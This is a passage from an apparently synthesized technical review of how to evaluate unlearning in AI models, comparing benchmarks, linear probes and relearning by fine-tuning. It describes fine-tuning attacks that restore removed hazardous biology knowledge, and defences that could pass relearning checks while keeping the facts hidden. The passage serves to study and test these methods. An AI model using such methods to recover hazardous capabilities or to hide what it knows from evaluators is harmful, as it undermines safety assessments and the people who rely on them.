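The results for Llama-3.1-8B include two more counterexamples. The table shows accuracy before and after the same fine-tuning. ATU is an unlearning method that barely changed this model, and "neighbouring biology" means questions about harmless or permitted biology.

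| Method | WMDP biology | Neighbouring biology | General exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATU | 69.8% → 70.5% | 75.0% → 80.0% | 65.7% → 66.5% |
| RMU | 32.9% → 69.4% | 60.0% → 77.5% | 64.7% → 64.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% → 24.7% | 25.0% → 25.0% | 26.8% → 28.7% |

The ATU and gradient ascent models both gained almost no WMDP accuracy from relearning, but neither result shows resistance to it. ATU had not lowered accuracy in the first place, so there was nothing to regain, and the gradient ascent model barely worked before or after relearning. All three destructive methods that Ataee and Triantafillou attacked on this Llama model regained at most 1.2 points on average across biology and cybersecurity. These small gains are not evidence of removal, because a broken model can't answer the questions correctly even if it still contains the knowledge.

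RMU's score on the hazardous questions, by contrast, rose by 36.5 points while its general accuracy stayed the same, so repair of general ability cannot explain the recovery. But its score on neighbouring biology questions also rose, by 17.5 points, which suggests that RMU had damaged harmless biology knowledge too and that fine-tuning repaired it. The biology score is imprecise, since its values are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests the test had only about 40 questions. Even so, evaluators should track neighbouring subjects as well as general ability, because an average over dozens of exam subjects can hide a loss in one.

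Better knowledge of harmless biology is still unlikely to explain RMU's whole recovery. The RMU model's final score was within half a point of the original model's 69.8%, far above the filtered models' scores of about 40%. The 50 documents could have taught it some of the answers, but the filtered models learned little from far more text.

Ataee and Triantafillou used one learning rate throughout and acknowledge that a stronger attack would recover more from every model. They claim only that the order of the models is meaningful at a fixed budget. The learning-rate experiments give reason to doubt even this claim, because the order of TAR and gradient difference changed with the rate.

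### Which check catches which problem

The checks in the table work best together, because a curve that looks like evidence of removal can have several other causes.

| Relearning result | Possible cause other than knowledge | Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow at one setting | A flat loss surface, or a defence trained against that setting | Search learning rates and optimisers for each model | Another setting recovers the score quickly |
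| Slow at every setting | A model that is hard to train on anything | Fine-tune it on a harmless new subject | It learns that subject slowly too |
| No gain | A collapsed model, or unlearning that did nothing | Track general ability and the starting score | General ability is near chance, or the target score never fell |
| Fast gain | General skill, or a subject that is easy to learn | Give a never-exposed model the same fine-tuning | It improves about as fast |
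| Fast gain | Shortcuts, or clues in the fine-tuning data | Test on questions that cannot be inferred | The gain disappears |
| Fast gain after severe damage | Repair of the model | Track general and neighbouring abilities | They rise along with the target score |

Few experiments combine these checks. Rosati and colleagues had no filtered model of the same design as their unlearned ones. Deeb and Roger had a control model that had never seen the information, but only for the invented birthdays. O'Brien and colleagues reported results for only one learning rate.

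A defence could also pass all of these checks while leaving the facts in place. If it obstructed fine-tuning only on the hazardous facts, the model would learn new subjects normally, keep its general scores and relearn slowly at every rate. Update-matched unlearning aims for this kind of selective resistance. Comparison with a never-exposed model would reveal the obstruction only if the defended model relearned more slowly. If the obstruction exactly cancelled the head start from the retained facts, the two relearning curves would match even though the defended model still had the facts.

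## What relearning shows that probes and benchmark scores do not

A relearning test can miss facts that a model still holds, so evaluators need to know when another test would find them. Two other tests take less compute. A benchmark such as WMDP scores the model's answers, and a linear probe is trained to predict the right answer from the model's activations. Learning what each test adds requires running several of them on the same models, which few researchers had done until recently. Lynch and colleagues surveyed 17 earlier studies of unlearning in language models. One included fine-tuning the unlearned model, two included searching its activations for knowledge, and none included both.

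### Where probes and fine-tuning agree

Lynch and colleagues tested the "Who's Harry Potter" model with both probes and relearning. They trained linear probes on the activations of this model and the original to pick the right answer to two-choice trivia questions. They also tried a kind of probe that needs no answer key. On easy questions, the probes were as accurate on the unlearned model as on the original. Fine-tuning the unlearned model on excerpts from the books restored much of its lost performance, so both tests suggest that the knowledge was still there.

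The probe result avoids one problem with the fine-tuning result, which is that the excerpts may have taught the model some of the answers. A probe leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it also learns from its training questions and may pick up on whatever makes an answer sound plausible. There was no comparison with a model that had never seen Harry Potter, which would have shown how well a probe could score from plausibility alone.

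Probes probably work well here because unlearning changed what the model wrote more than how it processed the question. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports this pattern in other unlearned models. It compares each layer's activations on the same text before and after unlearning, in five languages. The activations hardly changed in the first two-thirds of the layers, apart from a slightly larger drop in similarity for Chinese, then diverged sharply in the later layers. The paper concludes that the sensitive knowledge was still largely intact in the earlier layers. This is plausible, but similar activations are weaker evidence than a successful probe, because a single fact may account for only a tiny part of an activation.

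In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tracked a small model's outputs, activations and relearning over time. They trained it on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English only. The model had almost stopped writing French long before step 100, but its activations still differed between real and scrambled French sentences. That difference began to fade only after about step 100. If the researchers returned French to the training data before then, the model recovered it immediately, but if they did so later, it relearned French much less well.

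In this model, relearning was predictable from the activations but not from the outputs. However, the fine-tuning was ordinary training on English, so the result might not hold for an unlearning method that directly targets the activations.

In related experiments with an artificial grammar, Luo and colleagues found that the time needed to suppress an output was inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the time needed to lose the underlying representation was inversely proportional to its square. Tripling the learning rate made suppression three times as fast and loss of the representation nine times as fast. They attribute this loss to random drift in the weights, which builds up long after the outputs have changed. If unlearning works similarly, a developer who stops as soon as the benchmark score falls will usually stop too early to remove the underlying knowledge.

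### Why probes find little after RMU

By contrast, linear probes detect little hazardous knowledge in RMU models, but Deeb and Roger recovered most of the lost accuracy by fine-tuning on unrelated facts. A simplified model shows how both results can be true.

Suppose an early layer turns each question $x$ into a key $k(x)$ that identifies its subject, and a later layer uses the key to look up the answer:

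$$h(x) = W\,k(x).$$

The weights $W$ store the facts, and $h(x)$ is the activation that contains the answer. If unlearning changes the early layer so that every hazardous question produces the same meaningless key $\mathbf{u}$, the activation becomes $W\mathbf{u}$ for all of them. A probe that gets the same input every time can do no better than guess, even though $W$ has not changed. Moving the probe to an earlier layer doesn't help, because the activations there don't contain the answer yet.

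Fine-tuning can repair the early layer. If training on some hazardous questions makes that layer produce proper keys again, the lookup also works for questions that were not in the training data. Fine-tuning can therefore bring knowledge that is still in the weights back into the activations, revealing what no probe of the current activations would detect.

In practice, RMU pushes activations towards a random direction without fully replacing them, so a better probe might find some traces. But an earlier result from Hu and colleagues also suggests that the altered layer blocks the model's access to the knowledge. An RMU model recovered its written answers much better when they zeroed out that layer before fine-tuning.

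If an unlearning method is designed to scramble activations, a probe that detects no hazardous knowledge is weak evidence that the knowledge was removed. The same result is better evidence for methods that change only the outputs, but probes usually detect remaining knowledge after those methods.

### How far the activations have moved

Xu and colleagues tried to predict from a model's activations whether fine-tuning would restore its knowledge. They used four measures, each comparing the model before and after unlearning:

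- **PCA similarity** finds the direction along which a layer's activations vary most, and measures the angle between the old direction and the new one.
- **PCA shift** measures how far the activations have moved within the plane of the original model's two main directions.
- **Centered kernel alignment (CKA)** checks whether a layer still treats the same inputs as similar to each other. A score of 1 means that this structure is unchanged.
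- **Fisher information** estimates how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight, using the average squared gradient.

They also averaged the PCA shift over all $L$ layers to get a single number, the mean PCA distance:

$$d = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \left\|p_i^{\text{unlearned}} - p_i^{\text{original}}\right\|,$$

where $p_i$ is the position of layer $i$'s activations in that plane.

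After one round of unlearning, similarity and CKA stayed close to 1, and fine-tuning restored most of the lost accuracy. The more interesting results come from 100 rounds of gradient ascent on Yi-6B, averaged over four runs, with relearning on the forget set itself.

| Learning rate during unlearning | Forget-set accuracy after unlearning | Mean PCA distance after unlearning | Forget-set accuracy after relearning |
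|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 9.6 | 80.8% |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 11.5 | 80.0% |
| 0.00003 | 0.05% | 133.2 | 2.1% |

Even before relearning, the distance clearly identified the model that would not recover. Accuracy could not have done this reliably. When Xu and colleagues trained the model on random labels instead, two learning rates left it with almost identical forget-set accuracies of 0.1% and 0.0%. Relearning then raised the first to 80.8% and the second to only 4.3%. The other measures showed a similar pattern. CKA stayed high or recovered in the models that could relearn, and stayed low in those that couldn't.

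But the model whose activations moved furthest no longer worked. Its activations had moved almost as far on the retain set (121.5) as on the forget set, and its retain-set accuracy was only 1.8% even after relearning. The large distance reflected this general collapse, so it is little evidence of whether a method can remove selected knowledge from a working model.

Similar distances can also be followed by very different recoveries. In the table, a distance of 11.5 was followed by a gain of 71 points. The method that changes only the most influential weights produced a distance of 11.8, but relearning on half the retain set then added only nine points. The methods and the data both differed, so either could explain the difference in recovery. Xu and colleagues limit their claim to a fixed relearning budget and a fixed source of data.

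They also compared fine-tuning with attacks that change the weights little or not at all: adversarial prompts, jailbreaks, storing the weights at lower precision, and putting five examples from the forget set in the prompt. Only fine-tuning restored the knowledge in models that had collapsed but could still recover. An evaluator who tried only prompts would have grouped those models with the permanently damaged ones.

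### Residue that relearning misses

Probes can also detect something that a relearning test misses. The best evidence comes from image classifiers. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) used ten unlearning methods to make classifiers forget a whole class of pictures, and compared the results with networks retrained from scratch without that class.

The paper's own relearning test uses no pictures, only random points generated in the space of activations that feed the last layer. It relabels the points the classifier is least sure about as the forgotten class, then retrains only the last layer on them and on points the classifier labels confidently. A second test, from earlier work, rebuilds the forgotten class from five real pictures.

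For CIFAR-10, they also report the accuracy of a linear probe trained on the frozen network. The table gives averages over the dataset's ten classes, each forgotten by a separate network. Before relearning, the networks in every row recognised on average about 1% or less of the forgotten pictures, although one Bad Teacher network still recognised 10.3%.

| Network | Linear probe | Relearning from random points | Relearning from five pictures |
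|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 79.9% | 32.7% | 10.5% |
| Negative Gradient+ | 81.8% | 23.1% | 1.8% |
| SCRUB | 91.6% | 33.2% | 1.4% |
| Fine-tuning on the other classes | 92.6% | 32.0% | 4.8% |
| Bad Teacher | 92.4% | 96.2% | 70.9% |

Negative Gradient+ is a form of gradient difference. SCRUB trains a copy of the network to agree with the original on retained pictures and disagree with it on forgotten ones. Bad Teacher trains the network to imitate an untrained network on the forgotten pictures.

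The first row shows why probe accuracy needs a reference as much as relearning speed does. A network never trained on the forgotten class still has a probe accuracy of 80%, because the features it learned from the other nine classes also describe the tenth. The 81.8% for Negative Gradient+ is within two points of that, but without the reference it could be mistaken for a sign that the network had kept nearly everything.

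SCRUB and fine-tuning are the two methods for which probes detect leftover knowledge that relearning misses. Their probe accuracies are about 12 points above the retrained network's, and higher for all ten classes. Yet both recover about as much as the retrained network from random points, and less from five pictures, so neither relearning test indicates that they were ever trained on the class.

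However, both relearning tests are weak. A linear probe trains a new last layer on the frozen network using real, labelled pictures, so it is a kind of relearning with much better data. A fuller fine-tuning run might have found the same remaining knowledge. The disagreement is therefore good evidence that probes can find knowledge a quick relearning test misses, but weak evidence that they can find knowledge thorough relearning cannot.

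Relearning reveals how little it takes to use the information that remains, which a probe misses because it only tests whether the classes can still be told apart. Fine-tuning on the other classes and Bad Teacher have almost identical probe accuracies, but the forgotten class returns almost completely after Bad Teacher and only about a third of the time after fine-tuning. In a plot for one class, Bad Teacher had left the forgotten pictures in a compact cluster, which a small change to the last layer could relabel all at once.

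Even two relearning tests can give different results for the same network. After the DELETE method made a classifier forget five of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a similar dataset, the random-point test recovered nothing and the test with real pictures recovered 39%. The retrained network recovered only 8.2% from real pictures, so new learning alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Dehghani and colleagues warn that failing to observe relearning does not show that the knowledge was completely erased.

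Probe results vary between studies too. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) also tested SCRUB on CIFAR-10 with the same type of network, and found that its probe accuracy was close to that of retraining. Differences in how the two groups ran SCRUB or trained their probes may explain this. The same paper reports a misleadingly good probe result for a method called UNSIR. UNSIR lowered probe accuracy on the forgotten class to 54.2%, fairly close to the retrained network's, but accuracy on the retained classes fell to 23.9%. Probe accuracy on the forgotten class fell because the network had lost most of its useful features.

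### Very small differences from a retrained model

More sensitive comparisons can detect differences that may have no practical importance. Cosma and Finke (2026), in *RULER*, compare the activations of an unlearned network with those of a retrained one, record by record. Their main measure is

$$M_2 = \operatorname*{mean}_{x \in \text{forget}} \cos\big(h_u(x), h_r(x)\big) - \operatorname*{median}_{x \in \text{retain}} \cos\big(h_u(x), h_r(x)\big),$$

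where $h_u$ and $h_r$ are the activations just before the output layer in the unlearned and retrained networks. If unlearning worked, the two networks should agree about as well on forgotten records as on retained ones, and $M_2$ should be zero. A negative value suggests that traces of the forgotten records remain.

Four unlearning methods were tested on small networks trained on ten datasets of ordinary records, such as incomes and medical measurements. All four passed the usual output tests, including one that uses the network's outputs to predict whether a record was in its training data. Yet $M_2$ was significantly below zero in 10 of 12 combinations of method and forget-set size.

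These gaps are very small and depend on how the measure is defined. When Cosma and Finke replaced the median with a mean, the value rose by 0.0013 in one case and 0.0023 in another. On a simpler statistical test, this change cut the number of significant results from 12 to 3 and reversed the sign in five cases. They prefer the median because a few retained records match the retrained network unusually badly. Even so, a gap this small shows at most that the two networks differ slightly. To find out whether anyone could use the difference, a researcher would have to fine-tune both networks and see whether the unlearned one recovered faster.

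A second measure, $M_4$, needs no retrained network, so it would be useful for large models when no retrained version exists. It finds the retained record most similar to each forgotten one and checks whether that similarity is typical of retained records. For networks trained on images of faces, none of the unlearning methods brought $M_4$ back to the value expected after successful forgetting. But the measure assumes that memorised records have unusual positions in activation space, and its results vary so much between datasets that Cosma and Finke recommend it only as a check on one dataset at a time.

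### Choosing a test

| | Benchmark | Linear probe | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reads | The answers the model gives now | The activations the model produces now | What the model can do after its weights change |
| A positive result supports | The model can use the knowledge already | The activations contain the answer, or features that help predict it | The weights held a head start, if a never-exposed model recovers more slowly |
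| A negative result supports | Ordinary questions do not bring out the knowledge | This probe cannot read it from these layers | This fine-tuning does not bring it back |
| Cost | Lowest | Low: one pass through the questions and a small classifier | Highest: many training runs, and ideally a never-exposed model |
| Typical error | Mistakes suppression for removal | Misses scrambled knowledge, or counts general features as knowledge | Mistakes new learning for recovery, or slow training for removal |

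Benchmarks are the right test of what a user gets from a model today. If a company keeps the weights private and does not let customers fine-tune the model, that may be most of what it needs to know. A high score is also enough to show that the hazardous knowledge remains, but the output-matching experiment by Lee and colleagues showed that a model can score low without having lost it.

Probes are useful because they take little compute and cannot add knowledge to the model. They can also detect in minutes knowledge that fine-tuning would take much longer to bring out. In the filtered genome model that Wei and colleagues tested, a probe already predicted the effects of mutations about as well as the model's outputs did after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning.

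It therefore makes sense to run the tests from least to most resource-intensive and stop at the first convincing sign that the knowledge is still there. Relearning is most useful for models that have already passed tests with probes and benchmarks, particularly if the unlearning method scrambles activations.

### Relearning in safety arguments

A developer who wants to publish a model's weights may have to argue that the model cannot give much help with a biological or cyber attack, even after someone modifies it. If the developer argues that unlearning removed the knowledge, fast relearning refutes that claim, provided that the fine-tuning could not have taught the answers and that a model never exposed to the knowledge learns more slowly. One successful run is enough, even if many others failed. The model may still not be dangerous, since the recovered facts may be of little use to an attacker.

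Slow relearning is harder to interpret. Some developers and researchers treat it as strong evidence that a model lacks a capability, because fine-tuning adjusts the weights directly and doesn't depend on finding the right prompt. OpenAI, for example, counted the results of its fine-tuning test in favour of releasing gpt-oss. In Deeb and Roger's experiment, fine-tuning quickly recovered most of the birthdays that had been deliberately hidden, which also supports this view.

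The main objection to relearning tests is that researchers use only small amounts of fine-tuning. Even O'Brien and colleagues' long runs used only about 0.06% as many tokens as the model's original training. A determined attacker could use far more, and could also try other learning rates, optimisers and data. The choice of data alone can change the result. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model resisted training on biology papers, but its score rose quickly when Rosati and colleagues trained it on benchmark questions. Even if much of that rise was practice at the test, the resistance clearly did not extend to every kind of fine-tuning.

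How much fine-tuning a test needs depends on the claim it is meant to support. With enough data and computing power, anyone can teach the subject to a model that never knew it, so fine-tuning that extensive no longer shows what unlearning left behind. To support a claim that the knowledge was removed, the test only has to continue until a model never exposed to the material would have learned it. A claim that attackers cannot make the model dangerous requires testing with as much data and computing power as they could obtain, even if that is enough to teach the subject from scratch.

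The strength of a negative result also depends on how often the same search would miss knowledge that was really there. Let $p$ be the probability, before the test, that the knowledge is absent, and let $m$ be the chance that the search misses it if it is present. If a model without the knowledge never shows fast relearning, then after a negative result

$$P(\text{absent} \mid \text{no fast relearning}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,m}.$$

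Suppose $p$ is 50%. If the search misses hidden knowledge 30% of the time, a negative result raises the probability of absence to 77%. If it misses only 5% of the time, the probability rises to 95%. (These numbers are invented.)

Evaluators could estimate $m$ by running the same search on models in which they had deliberately hidden knowledge. Deeb and Roger's birthday model would be too easy a test on its own, because its facts came back quickly. A harder set would include models protected by layered unlearning, which hides groups of facts separately, and by SpecDef, which makes fine-tuning break down. If the search recovered the knowledge from all of these models, a negative result on another model would be much more convincing, although the estimate would still cover only the hiding methods that evaluators had thought to include.
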